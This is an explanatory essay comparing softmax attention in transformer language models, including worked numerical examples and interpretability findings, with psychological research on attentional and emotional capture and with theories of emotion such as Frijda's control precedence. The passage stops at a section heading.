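# Attention in transformers and attentional capture in theories of emotion

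## The question, and how softmax attention works

Psychologists use "attention" to mean the selection of some things over others for a mind to process. In machine learning, the word refers to a weighted average that is central to the transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other large language model. Psychological attention has long had a place in theories of emotion, and many theorists hold that an emotion takes over a person's attention and keeps it on whatever set the emotion off. Language models sometimes write as though something had alarmed or pleased them, which raises the question of whether their attention calculation has anything to do with it.

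Suppose someone is proofreading a recipe and finds the line "there is smoke coming under my door" between two of the steps. The line contains nothing to correct, but nearly anyone would stop proofreading, because whoever typed it may be in danger. Psychologists use the term *attentional capture* for an involuntary shift of attention to something the current task did not call for. The line about smoke also bears on a *concern*, meaning one of the reader's own goals, needs or values (here, that other people should come to no harm), and everything the reader does in the next minute will be about the smoke. *Emotional capture* is capture that happens because of a concern and then holds control of processing.

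A language model given the same recipe and request might fix the commas and leave the smoke line untouched, delete the line as a stray, or break off and tell the user to get out and call the fire service. The architecture allows all three responses, and which one occurs depends on the model and its training. But in all three cases the model computes attention weights for the words of the smoke line, just as it does for "two tablespoons of oil". Answering the question therefore requires knowing what those weights do, not just that they exist.

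The comparison matters because some theories define emotion by its role in a mind's architecture. On such a theory, fear is whatever state registers a threat to a creature's concerns, interrupts what the creature was doing and directs its processing towards the threat. A brain can produce such a state, and perhaps other systems can too. Capturing attention is often part of the definition. The psychologist Nico Frijda used the term "control precedence" for the way an emotion's aims take priority over whatever else the person was doing. If a theory with this requirement is right, a machine can have emotions only if something can capture its attention, though it would have to meet other conditions too. Whether a machine meets this requirement will matter little to someone who thinks an emotion is fundamentally a bodily feeling.

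Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern for each emotion from its internal activity on those stories. One of their test prompts, in which a user writes that someone is breaking into the apartment and that the phone is almost dead, resembles the smoke line. Prompts about threats like this one made the "afraid" pattern more active. When the researchers artificially strengthened some of the patterns, the model's stated preferences changed. They call the phenomenon "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply any subjective experience. Whether softmax attention contributes to it depends on how that kind of attention works.

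### From a text to the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, the model receives the phrase "so long and thanks for" and returns a probability for every possible next word, such as 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the". To produce text, a program draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Chatbots generate everything they write this way.

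The units are tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Most common English words are a single token, but Jurafsky and Martin show a 12-word German title that comes to 27 tokens. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers it learned for that token during training, and combines this with information about the token's position in the text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, which was built for machine translation and used vectors of 512 numbers. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, uses vectors of 16,384 numbers.

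From then on, each position in the text has its own running vector, and the rest of the network is a stack of layers that add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds back a result, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it. By the upper layers, the vector at "door" can therefore also hold the information that this door has smoke under it and that the sentence does not belong in a recipe.

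Each layer works in two stages. Softmax attention comes first and brings in information from other positions. Then comes a feed-forward block, which multiplies the running vector by a matrix, sets the negative numbers in the result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out a normalising step that keeps the numbers in a convenient range, one layer does this to the vector $x_i$ at position $i$:

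$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{Attention}(x_i;\ x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{FeedForward}(x_i)$$

The second line contains only $x_i$, so the feed-forward block works on each position alone. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) points out that attention is the only component that takes in information from other positions. Without it, the word "smoke" could not affect the vector at "door", and neither word could affect the reply.

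A token therefore does not need attention weight to be processed. The vectors at "flour" and "smoke" go through every layer and every feed-forward block whether or not any other position gives them weight. The weights determine how much information passes between positions. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, contrast people, whose limited capacity forces them to choose what to process, with transformers, which can process all parts of their input in parallel given enough hardware.

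After the last layer, the model compares the running vector at the final position with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in Llama 3.1, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. The matrices in all these steps are the model's parameters. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next. After training, they stay fixed while the model runs. Engineers often call the parameters "weights", but they are different from attention weights, which the model computes afresh for every text.

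### The operation itself

Vaswani and colleagues wrote softmax attention in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The capital letters are matrices with one row per position, so that a computer can treat all positions at once. It is easier to follow for a single position, say the one just before the model begins its reply to the proofreading request. Call it position $i$, and let $j$ stand for any position up to and including it. The model makes three vectors out of the running vectors, each by multiplying with a matrix that training has fixed:

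$$q_i = x_iW^Q \qquad k_j = x_jW^K \qquad v_j = x_jW^V$$

The *query* $q_i$ belongs to the position that is receiving information. Each position that might supply information has a *key* $k_j$, which the model compares with the query, and a *value* $v_j$, which is what it would pass on. The names suggest a person going through a filing cabinet, with a question in mind, labels on the folders and papers inside. They came from an earlier line of research on networks with an external memory. Nobody is searching here, though; there are three matrix multiplications and a comparison. The rest is

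$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} \qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}} \qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point in a similar direction. This gives each token $j$ a score. The softmax function, the middle expression, raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which turns any set of scores into positive attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one. The output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$.

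Suppose only four tokens are in range, "smoke", "door", "flour" and "the", with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The powers of $e$ are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Each extra point of score multiplies a token's weight by 2.72 relative to the others.

Because of the division by the total, raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others. If the score of "smoke" rises from 2 to 5, its weight goes up to 0.97, and the weights of the other three tokens fall to about 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, although their scores have not changed. This is the part of the mathematics that looks most like one thing crowding out the rest. A token's weight also depends on how many other tokens there are and on their scores. Among 999 tokens that score 0, "smoke" with a score of 2 has a weight of only 0.007, and it would need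 a score of about 6.9 to take half the total. No finite score brings a weight down to exactly zero, so "flour" and "the" always keep some share. The weights must sum to one even if no token in range is useful, a constraint that has a bearing on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive large weights regardless of their content.

Dividing by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps the attention weights from becoming too concentrated. Vaswani and colleagues give the reasoning in a footnote. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently, with mean 0 and variance 1, then each product of two entries also has mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product is a sum of $d$ such products, so it has variance $d$ and is typically about $\sqrt d$ in size. In their model $d$ was 64, so typical dot products would have been around 8. Two tokens whose scores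 differ by 8 get weights in a ratio of roughly 3,000 to 1, so nearly all the weight would go to one token. They suspected that training would then suffer, because the softmax output would hardly respond to small changes in the scores, and training relies on those responses. Dividing by 8 brings the typical score back to about 1.

In a language model the sum runs only over positions up to $i$. During training the model handles a whole passage at once, and each position would otherwise draw on the tokens it has to predict. A *mask* prevents this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of exactly zero. In the proofreading case, the smoke line can therefore affect the rest of the recipe and the reply, but not the vectors at the recipe steps above it. If the request to proofread is at the top, the positions inside the smoke line can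 draw on it.

Since later tokens never change the vectors at earlier positions, the model can keep the keys and values it has already computed. Engineers call the store the KV cache. For each new token the model computes one new query, key and value per head and compares the query with all the stored keys. The smoke line thus stays available, in the same form, at every later step for as long as the text remains in the model's context, and so do the onions. A person has to keep a thing in mind or forget it; here the line is equally on file at the first word of the reply and at the five-hundredth, and what may vary is the weight it receives. Sofroniew and colleagues give this arrangement a part in their account of emotion. They did not find an emotional state of the assistant that persists in the model's activity from token to token. They found representations of whichever emotion was relevant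 at a given position, and they point out that the model can keep track of someone's emotion over a conversation by attending back to the positions where those representations lie. (In this technical use, one position attends to another when it gives it weight.)

One copy of this operation is an *attention head*. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, each with its own matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ and therefore its own attention weights. Another matrix, $W^O$, converts their outputs to the length of the running vector, and the sum is added to that vector. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer because a single average would blur together different kinds of information from different places. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads in each of its 126 layers, or 16,128 in total. Each head has a separate set of attention weights for every position in the text, so a recipe of 500 tokens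 has about eight million sets. A sentence like "the model's attention was on the smoke" does not specify which set it refers to.

Much of what attention heads do is routine. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined individual heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic model. The model splits the year 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and at the second token, one head gives weight to the first. It does this strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, a limit the researchers had not expected from their first look at the head. The same head also connects the pieces of long words to each other and line breaks to earlier line breaks. Another head is involved in rhyme. At the word "gleam", it gives weight to the line break after "dream", and what it copies from there makes a line break more likely to come next.

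A third head from the same study is more relevant to the smoke line. The researchers wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are all in a certain country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, this head gave more weight from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city, so it was responding to the odd one out. A line about smoke is also the odd one out in a recipe, and a head of this general type could give it a large weight for that reason alone, just as it could for a line about property tax. A large weight on the smoke line would not show that danger had anything to do with it.

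### Why a large weight can carry little

A token's attention weight does not by itself measure its influence, although the discussion so far has treated it that way, as people commonly do when they look at pictures of attention weights. A token contributes its weight multiplied by its value vector, which may be long or short. Elhage and colleagues make the more general point that which tokens a head moves information from is completely separable from what information it moves. The query and key matrices determine the first, and the value and output matrices determine the second.

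The four-token case shows how much the two can differ. The scores below are the same as before, and the lengths of the value vectors are invented.

| Token | Score | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoke | 2 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| door | 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| flour | 0 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.83 |
| the | 0 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |

"Smoke" has more than seven times the weight of "flour", but "flour" adds more than twice as much to the output. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2. That is twice what a token with all the weight would add if its value vector had length 1. The paper criticizes many interpretations of attention weights for ignoring the lengths of the value vectors.

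A token in a trained model can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, using BERT, an early transformer from Google that reads a text in both directions and fills in missing words. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through all 144 of its heads and recorded each token's attention weight and the length of the vector it would pass on (after both the value and the output matrix). Like earlier researchers, they found that BERT puts remarkably large weights on full stops, commas, and the special markers that open a passage or separate two passages. But when they multiplied the weights by the lengths, the contributions of these tokens were generally small. For the separator marker, weight and length had a strong negative rank correlation (−0.69), meaning that the vector tended to be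 short where the weight was large.

They also found that BERT reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, not lower attention weights. A word's rarity correlated strongly with the length of its vector (a rank correlation of 0.75) but hardly at all with its attention weight (0.06). Someone who looked only at the attention weights could therefore miss that an unusual word like "smoke" counted for more than "the".

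The correction is usually small for ordinary words. In a typical BERT head, the lengths were mostly between 0.78 and 1.22 times their average, so the weight is a rough guide to an ordinary word's contribution. The large discrepancies are with markers and punctuation. BERT is also small and old, and it is not the kind of model that writes replies. Its particular numbers do not carry over to today's models, but the formula does, with weight and value as separate factors.

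A weight can also mislead because a head gives weight to a position, and by the middle layers a position holds much more than its own word. Multiplying by lengths doesn't fix this. In one text, Luger and colleagues found that their odd-one-out head gave a large weight, 0.87, from the "Ivory" of "Ivory Coast" back to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a laugh. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the running vector at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. So if a head put a large weight on the word "door" in the recipe, it might be drawing on the door, on the smoke, or on something from two lines earlier that an earlier head had written there. A head could also draw on the smoke without giving any weight to the token "smoke".

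A token can contribute a long vector without affecting the output. Value vectors that point in opposite directions cancel in the sum, and a later layer multiplies the running vector by its own matrices, which can remove what a head has added. A more convincing test is to change the attention weight and see whether the output changes. Before Kobayashi and colleagues' work, researchers had tried this with the very large weights on BERT's separator marker, and changing them had made no difference to the words BERT predicted.

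### How the operation got its name

The transformer's attention mechanism comes from a 2014 translation system. Neural translation systems at the time encoded a whole sentence in one fixed-length vector and generated the translation from it, and they did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector for each source word. For each word of the translation, their system scored all the source vectors, put the scores through a softmax, and used the results to take a weighted average of the vectors. The scores came from a small neural network instead of a dot product, but the step otherwise matches the formula above. In versions trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, from 17.82 to 26.75,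 and the system still translated long sentences well.

Dzmitry Bahdanau, then a student in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, called the system RNNSearch, after its recurrent neural networks and its "soft search" through the source sentence. Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* includes recollections from both men. Bahdanau remembers being inspired by translation exercises at school, in which one's gaze moves back and forth between the two texts, and admits that "the name was not great". Bengio supplied the better name, "attention", in one of the final passes over the paper. The word hardly appears in the text, where the method section offers it as an informal explanation: "Intuitively, this implements a mechanism of attention in the decoder".

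Bengio explains the choice by how people translate. A translator looks back at a word or a few words, in their context, before deciding on the next word, rather than reading a French book to the end and then writing the English from memory. Training by small adjustments requires quantities that vary smoothly, so the network could not simply select one place in the text and ignore the rest. Instead, it had what Bengio calls a total budget of attention to split across all the places at once. After training, he says, most of the budget would go to one or two of them.

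The comparison suited Bahdanau's translation system, which produced one set of weights for each word of output. Plotting the weights showed *zone* in the French lining up with "Area" in the English. Bahdanau says he did not foresee the operation becoming a lower-level building block, as it did in the transformer, which has thousands of heads and sets of weights that mostly don't correspond to any glance a translator would make. Millière (2025), in *Transformers*, calls the label potentially misleading, and a statistician might have called the operation kernel smoothing, an old method of averaging data points by their similarity. The translator in Bengio's comparison also looks back on purpose, because the next word of the translation requires it. Neither man's account of the name involves attention being pulled away from a task, as the smoke line pulls a reader's.

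## Attentional capture in people, and what emotional stimuli add to it

Psychologists usually test whether something has pulled a person's attention off a task by measuring how much worse the person does the task. For example, someone looking for a green circle takes slightly longer when a red square is also on the screen. Most of the evidence about attentional capture consists of small delays like this, along with missed targets, eye movements and brain recordings, and nearly all of it concerns vision. These experiments are much simpler than the case of the proofreader and the smoke line, but they are valuable for the rival explanations that researchers had to rule out before concluding that a stimulus had captured attention.

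### Competition and the priority map

People cannot process everything that reaches their senses. *Attentional Bias for Positive Emotional Stimuli* (Pool, Brosch and colleagues, 2016) describes attention as the function that selects which stimuli get a person's limited resources. Stimuli therefore have to compete for processing, unlike tokens in a transformer.

Some of this competition happens in single neurons. A neuron in the visual cortex responds to one patch of the visual field. When two objects fall inside the patch, a neuron that responds strongly to one responds less than it would if that object were alone. If the viewer attends to one object, the neuron behaves roughly as though the other were absent. *When Emotion Blinds* (Wang, Kennedy and Most, 2012) summarises the theory built on recordings of such neurons, called *biased competition*, which treats attention as a bias in favour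 of one competitor. An object can gain that bias by standing out from its surroundings or by being what the viewer is looking for.

Psychologists long classified every shift of attention as either stimulus-driven or goal-driven. Stimulus-driven shifts are faster. According to *Visual Selection* (Theeuwes, 2018), attention takes about 100 milliseconds to shift to something that suddenly appears at the edge of view, and 200 to 300 to shift deliberately in response to an instruction. But some cases fit neither kind. In one experiment that Theeuwes describes, people searched for a coloured target and sometimes earned a high reward. They knew that after a high reward the target would change colour 80% of the time. They stayed biased towards the old colour, although this slowed their search and cost them money.

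In 2012 Theeuwes, with Awh and Belopolsky, proposed a third influence for such cases, *selection history*, which covers the lasting effects of what a person has attended to before and the outcomes. In their diagram, current goals, physical salience and selection history all feed into a *priority map*, which gives each location in the visual field a level of priority. All three can raise that level, and in later versions history can also lower it, for instance at a place where distractors often appear. Attention then goes to the location with the highest priority, a winner-take-all rule, whereas softmax attention gives every token in range a share.

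### The dispute over salient distractors

Researchers have argued for decades about how much physical salience alone can capture attention. Theeuwes (1992), in *Perceptual selectivity for color and form*, had people look for a green circle among green squares, in a ring of five, seven or nine shapes. They pressed one of two keys to report whether a short line inside the circle was horizontal or vertical. In half of the trials, one of the squares was red. The red square slowed people down even though they knew that the target was always the green circle. The delay persisted when eight more people did 1,728 trials each. Extra squares made little difference to response times, so people were not checking the shapes one by one.

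A lone square did not slow people who were looking for a green circle among red circles. Theeuwes attributed this to colour standing out more than shape in these displays. People found the same green circle about 60 milliseconds faster among red circles than among green squares. If attention goes first to whatever stands out most, then a red square among green squares will draw it before the green circle does, whatever the person intends.

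Folk, Remington and Johnston came to nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. *Progress Toward Resolving the Attentional Capture Debate* (Luck, Gaspelin and colleagues, 2021), a joint paper by researchers from the opposing camps, describes their method. Shortly before the search display, a cue appeared at one of the target's possible locations, but it did not predict where the target would be. When people were searching for something red, a red cue drew their attention and a sudden white one did not. Folk and the others concluded that a stimulus captures attention only if it matches what the person is set to look for. Such capture depends on the task, but it is still involuntary, since the red cue does not help the person find the target.

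The two views coexisted for so long partly because researchers can't directly observe what a person is set to look for. The green circle in Theeuwes's display was the only odd shape, so people could have found it by looking for anything odd, and the red square would also have matched that search. Bacon and Egeth tested this in 1994 by adding several other shapes, so that people had to look for a particular shape. The effect of the odd colour then shrank or disappeared.

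The recipe example has the same problem. A proofreader is looking for things that do not belong, so the line about smoke might catch their attention for that reason alone.

If a red square does not delay people's responses, it may have failed to capture attention, or it may have captured it too briefly to have an effect. Gaspelin and Luck therefore recorded where people looked first. When people searched for a particular shape, their first glance landed on the oddly coloured item less often than on an ordinary distractor. This was true even of the fastest eye movements, which began about 175 milliseconds after the display appeared. Gaspelin and Luck concluded that an odd colour produces an "attend-to-me" signal and that the visual system can learn to suppress it. This suppression builds up over several trials with the same colour, but telling people which colour to ignore does not produce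 it. When researchers announce a new colour to ignore before each trial, that colour captures attention.

By 2021 both camps agreed that some stimuli, such as sudden appearances and odd colours, automatically generate a priority signal, which captures attention if nothing in the person's current settings opposes it. They also agreed that people can avoid the capture with the right settings. They still disagree about how strong a signal people can resist. Wang and Theeuwes repeated one of the suppression experiments and found the same suppression with four items on the screen, but with ten items the odd colour stood out more and captured attention.

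Theeuwes (2023), in *The Attentional Capture Debate*, argues that people in the suppression studies searched a small area at a time and ignored whatever lay outside it. Gaspelin, Egeth and Luck (2023), in *A Critique of the Attentional Window Account of Capture Failures*, reply that those people took in enough detail across the display to guide their search towards the right shape, which they could not have done with such a narrow focus.

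Anderson (2021), in *Time to stop calling it attentional “capture” and embrace a mechanistic understanding*, responded to the joint paper by proposing that the field drop the word "capture" and study how the brain sets priority. The proposal has some merit, because "capture" sounds like an event that either happens or doesn't, while the experiments suggest that several influences add up and any of them can decide the outcome. For emotion, the question is then whether an item's relevance to a person's concerns is one of those influences, separate from its appearance and its fit with the task.

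### A colour that used to pay

An experiment that used small payments to give value to plain colours addresses that question more directly. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, had 26 people search for red and green targets over 1,008 trials. For half of them, correct responses usually earned five cents for red targets and one cent for green ones. For the other half, the amounts were reversed. Nobody explained the scheme to them. Then the payments stopped, and people had to find the odd shape among six and ignore colour. The odd shape was never red or green, but in half of the trials one of the other shapes was.

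| Colours present | Average response time |
|---|---|
| No red or green shape | 665 ms |
| A shape in the low-reward colour | 673 ms |
| A shape in the high-reward colour | 681 ms |

The 16-millisecond delay was tiny but consistent, appearing even among people's fastest responses. The low-reward colour caused a smaller delay. Eight people who had not done the training were no slower when red or green was present, so the colours were not distracting in themselves. The distractor also seems to have drawn attention to its location. In a second group of 24 people, responses were 66 milliseconds slower when the target appeared where a high-reward distractor had been on the previous trial. People typically respond more slowly at a location after attending to it and then shifting their attention away. The effect was still present when 19 of the 24 were tested again 4 to 21 days later.

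The slowing may have come from the money or just from practice in looking for red and green. Ten more people did the full training for a flat fee, and the colours did not slow them afterwards, but ten people is a small group for ruling out a delay of this size. *Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* repeats the concern that the later effect may come from selecting the valuable colour over and over during training, and not from its value. Bucker and Theeuwes (2016) removed the selecting in *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture*. Their participants did an unrelated task at the centre of the screen while coloured shapes appeared, followed by rewards that did not depend on any response. They concluded from a later test without rewards that pairing a colour with reward is enough to produce capture.

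By the time of the test, a red shape is neither good nor bad for anyone, but it still draws attention because of the value red used to have. An item can therefore keep its priority after the concern that gave it value has lapsed, so value-driven capture is not by itself emotional capture. This distinction matters for language models because their responses to words also come from training. A model could give the word "smoke" priority because the word was useful during training, even if smoke threatens nothing the model cares about.

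### Emotional words and pictures

Experiments on emotion use the same logic, with words, faces and photographs in place of coloured shapes. In the emotional Stroop task, which is the simplest to run, a person sees words in coloured ink and names the colour as fast as possible, ignoring the meaning. If the person is slower to name the colour of "cancer" than that of "carpet", the meaning has interfered. But the colour and the meaning belong to the same word, so the delay cannot show that attention moved from one thing to another. Pool and colleagues report that researchers first attributed the delay to a rapid early process, but that newer evidence points to a later difficulty in moving attention away from the word.

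The dot-probe task separates the emotional item from the target. Two pictures appear side by side, one threatening and one neutral. They vanish, and a small target appears where one of them was. People who had turned to the threatening picture respond faster to a target on that side. In the basic version, the faster response could mean that they turned to the threat quickly or were slow to leave it. Some researchers add trials with two neutral pictures to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a person takes 500 milliseconds to respond after two neutral pictures, 490 when the target replaces the threat, and 520 when it appears on the opposite side. The usual score is the difference between the last two, 30 milliseconds. Comparing each with the neutral trials divides that score into a 10-millisecond gain from turning to the threat and a 20-millisecond delay in leaving it.

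Dot-probe scores have a reputation for poor reliability, meaning that a person who takes the test twice can get quite different results. Part of the reason is arithmetical. The score is a difference between two averages. Subtraction removes most of what is stable about a person, such as being generally quick or slow, and keeps the noise from both averages. If the two averages vary equally across people, each has a reliability of 0.90, and they correlate at 0.85, the reliability of the difference is

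$$\frac{0.90-0.85}{1-0.85}\approx 0.33$$

Researchers can still detect a bias in the average of a large group. They can conclude much less about any one person, and a real link between the bias and anxiety will look weaker than it is.

Emotional pictures can also make people miss things that appear shortly afterwards. In a 2005 experiment by Most and colleagues, described by Wang and colleagues, people watched photographs of landscapes and buildings at a rate of ten per second. One photograph was turned on its side, and they had to report which way. An irrelevant picture came either two or eight places before it. At eight places (0.8 seconds), people were right more than 90% of the time whatever the irrelevant picture showed. At two places (0.2 seconds), they were less accurate if it showed something like violence, a threatening animal or a medical injury than if it showed people or animals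 in an unemotional scene. Researchers call this *emotion-induced blindness*. The review *Don’t look now! Emotion-induced blindness* explains that they usually measure it by comparing accuracy after emotional and neutral pictures at a short interval.

Scrambled copies of the unpleasant pictures, with the same colours and brightness, did not have the same effect. In another experiment, neutral pictures caused similar blindness after people learned to associate them with an unpleasant burst of noise, so the pictures' emotional significance must have come from learning. Erotic pictures also cause this blindness, which suggests that a picture needs to be arousing but need not be unpleasant.

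In similar streams, a distractor that shares the target's defining feature can also make people miss the target, so this blindness is not unique to emotion. Wang and colleagues still suspect that emotional pictures work differently from an ordinary shift of attention. When two streams ran at once, an unpleasant picture made people miss targets in its own stream more than targets in the other, the opposite of what one would expect if it had pulled attention to its location. They suggest that the picture and the target compete to be what the person sees at that place and moment, and that the emotional picture tends to win. When the target was the last picture in its stream, with nothing after it to mask it, people did worse in the other stream, as one would expect from a shift of attention. An emotional picture can apparently both compete with the target and shift attention, so an experimenter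 who measures only one of these effects may miss the other.

Goals can weaken emotion-induced blindness. It decreased when people knew that the target would always be a building and so had a clearer idea of what to look for, but only in those with low scores on a measure related to anxiety. In another set of experiments, women did the task while their male partners, seated nearby, rated either landscapes or photographs of women who were supposedly single and on campus. The more uneasy a woman said she was about her partner rating other women, the more emotion-induced blindness she showed after unpleasant pictures. This link was absent for pleasant pictures and while the partner rated landscapes. The finding is a correlation, but a fixed trait would not easily explain it, since the same women took part in both conditions. The unease may have raised the priority of unpleasant things in general,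 not just those related to the relationship.

### How strong the effect is, and what causes it

*Threat-related attentional bias in anxious and nonanxious individuals* (Bar-Haim, Lamy and colleagues, 2007) is a meta-analysis of 172 studies with 2,263 anxious and 1,768 non-anxious people. Anxious people showed a bias towards threat with an effect size of 0.45, or just under half a standard deviation, while non-anxious people showed no such bias. The bias was about as large in people with a clinical disorder as in people who were only prone to anxiety, and it appeared even with threats that people did not consciously see.

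That last result counts against assuming that every threat captures the attention of every healthy person. It does not quite contradict the results on emotion-induced blindness, in which gruesome photographs disrupted perception in people who had not been selected for anxiety. A photograph of an injury may be a stronger stimulus than the word "injury" or an angry face, and the tasks measure different things.

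Pool and colleagues analysed 243 studies with 9,120 healthy people and found an attentional bias towards pleasant over neutral stimuli, with an effect size of 0.26, which they call modest. The bias varied with how arousing the stimuli were, and it was significantly larger when a stimulus related to a specific concern of the participants, such as food for someone hungry. Threat cannot fully explain emotional effects on attention, since food is not threatening. Relevance to a concern accounts for more of the evidence, because injuries, erotic pictures and food can all matter to the person looking.

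Comparing different studies cannot fully separate relevance from arousal, because the two tend to go together and the studies also differ in other ways. A sandwich, for example, is probably more exciting, as well as more relevant, to a hungry person than to a full one. A better test would show the same pictures to the same people before and after a meal.

Researchers also disagree about whether emotional capture needs any spare attention. Pool and colleagues found larger biases in tasks that measure early processing, and they cite recordings in which emotional stimuli altered brain responses within 150 milliseconds. Both findings favour a rapid, involuntary process. But some experimenters find that a sufficiently demanding task seems to abolish the processing of emotional distractors. Effects can also depend on what people are doing with the material. In one experiment, people saw one negative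 and two neutral words and then had to bring one of them back to mind. They were slower with a neutral word than with the negative one. *Mental rubbernecking to negative information depends on task context* (Johnson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2006) built on this experiment and, as its title indicates, the pull of the negative word depends on the context. Similarly, in the debate over coloured shapes, both camps came to accept that a strong signal can fail to capture attention if the task is set up against it.

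### What an experiment has to show

The item must have no use in the task. Theeuwes applies this strictly, saying the distractor should never be the target, so that attending to it can only hurt performance. If the distractor is the target as often as any other item, people lose nothing by checking it first and may do so on purpose. The smoke line fails this test when the instruction is to find whatever is wrong with the text. It would pass if the instruction were to count the ingredients in the numbered steps and the line contained none.

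Performance must then be worse than on the same task without the item. Counting ingredients more slowly after the smoke line, or missing the next one, would meet this requirement. Noticing the line and being able to repeat it later would not, because a person can take something in without losing track of anything else. *Attentional Capture From Inside vs. Outside the Attentional Focus* raises the question of whether the impairments that psychologists measure are the same phenomenon, so it helps to measure more than one. Theeuwes points out that people who check shapes one by one may even finish sooner when an odd colour is present, since they can skip that item.

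Experimenters must control for physical salience separately. *About time?*, a recent experiment on emotion-induced blindness, used software to reduce differences in brightness between the pictures. Scrambled copies control for colour and brightness, but they contain nothing recognisable, so an experimenter still needs intact neutral pictures for comparison. The neatest method is to give a neutral item emotional meaning during the experiment. Theeuwes reviews studies in which a stimulus that had preceded electric shocks captured attention more than an equally conspicuous one that had not.

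Text can be physically salient, for example through capital letters and exclamation marks, and words differ in how common they are. People read rare words more slowly, and a list of alarming words can easily contain rarer words than the neutral list, so a delay in a Stroop task might come from the words' rarity rather than from their meaning. Experimenters therefore match the lists for frequency and length. The same precaution applies to language models, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT gave rarer words longer vectors. For the recipe, a fair comparison would be an equally unexpected line of about the same length, with equally common words, such as "there is carpet coming under my door".

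With all these controls, a longer delay after the smoke line than after the carpet line would be good evidence that the smoke line's meaning had captured attention. To show that a concern was responsible, an experimenter would have to keep the words and change what is at stake, for instance by telling some readers that the line comes from a play. The delay would also have to last. Emotion-induced blindness is over in less than a second, and the colour that used to earn a reward slows people by about a sixtieth of a second. Someone who believes the smoke is real will abandon the recipe, and most theories of emotion set out to explain this longer hold on a person's thoughts and actions.

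## What theories of emotion require of attention

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, treated emotion as a solution to a scheduling problem. A mind that can do only a few things at a time and works through its goals in order also needs a background process that monitors for urgent needs and can interrupt the current goal to meet them. Simon identified emotion with that interruption. He thought it usually helps and becomes disruptive only when the stimulus keeps interrupting the person's response to it.

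*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (Oatley and Johnson-Laird, 1987) describes in more detail what happens after the interruption. It proposes at least five basic internal signals, for happiness, sadness, anxiety, anger and disgust, which carry no message and spread through the whole mind. Each signal puts the mind into a mode with its own priority, and the mode lasts until the person satisfies or abandons that priority.

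### Control precedence

Nico Frijda put readiness for action at the centre of emotion. *Impulsive action* (Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld, 2014) describes a sequence that starts with appraisal. Within a fraction of a second, and mostly without awareness, a person takes an event as good or bad for something they care about. Such concerns include survival, self-esteem, knowing the truth and the well-being of other people. The appraisal makes the person ready to change their relation to the event, for instance by getting away from it, attacking it or staying close to it. This readiness has an aim that different movements can serve. For example, a frightened person may run, hide behind a wall or throw something into the pursuer's path.

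Control precedence, the hold that such an aim has on the person, shows in several ways. People persist until they reach a particular end state, and resume if interrupted. They attend too much to whatever fits the action, neglect other information, and pass over other things they could be doing. Frijda and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps making reproaches after the other person has apologised. They also cite a finding that violent marital fights involve more stab wounds than the average knife killing. When people rate these features for a past emotional episode, the total correlates with how intense they say the emotion was, so control precedence comes in degrees.

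A proofreader could therefore feel a slight readiness to act on the line about smoke, as a passing urge to check on the writer, and still finish the page. If that readiness had more control precedence, the proofreader would stop working on the recipe, try to reach the writer, and try again when nobody answered.

### Perturbance

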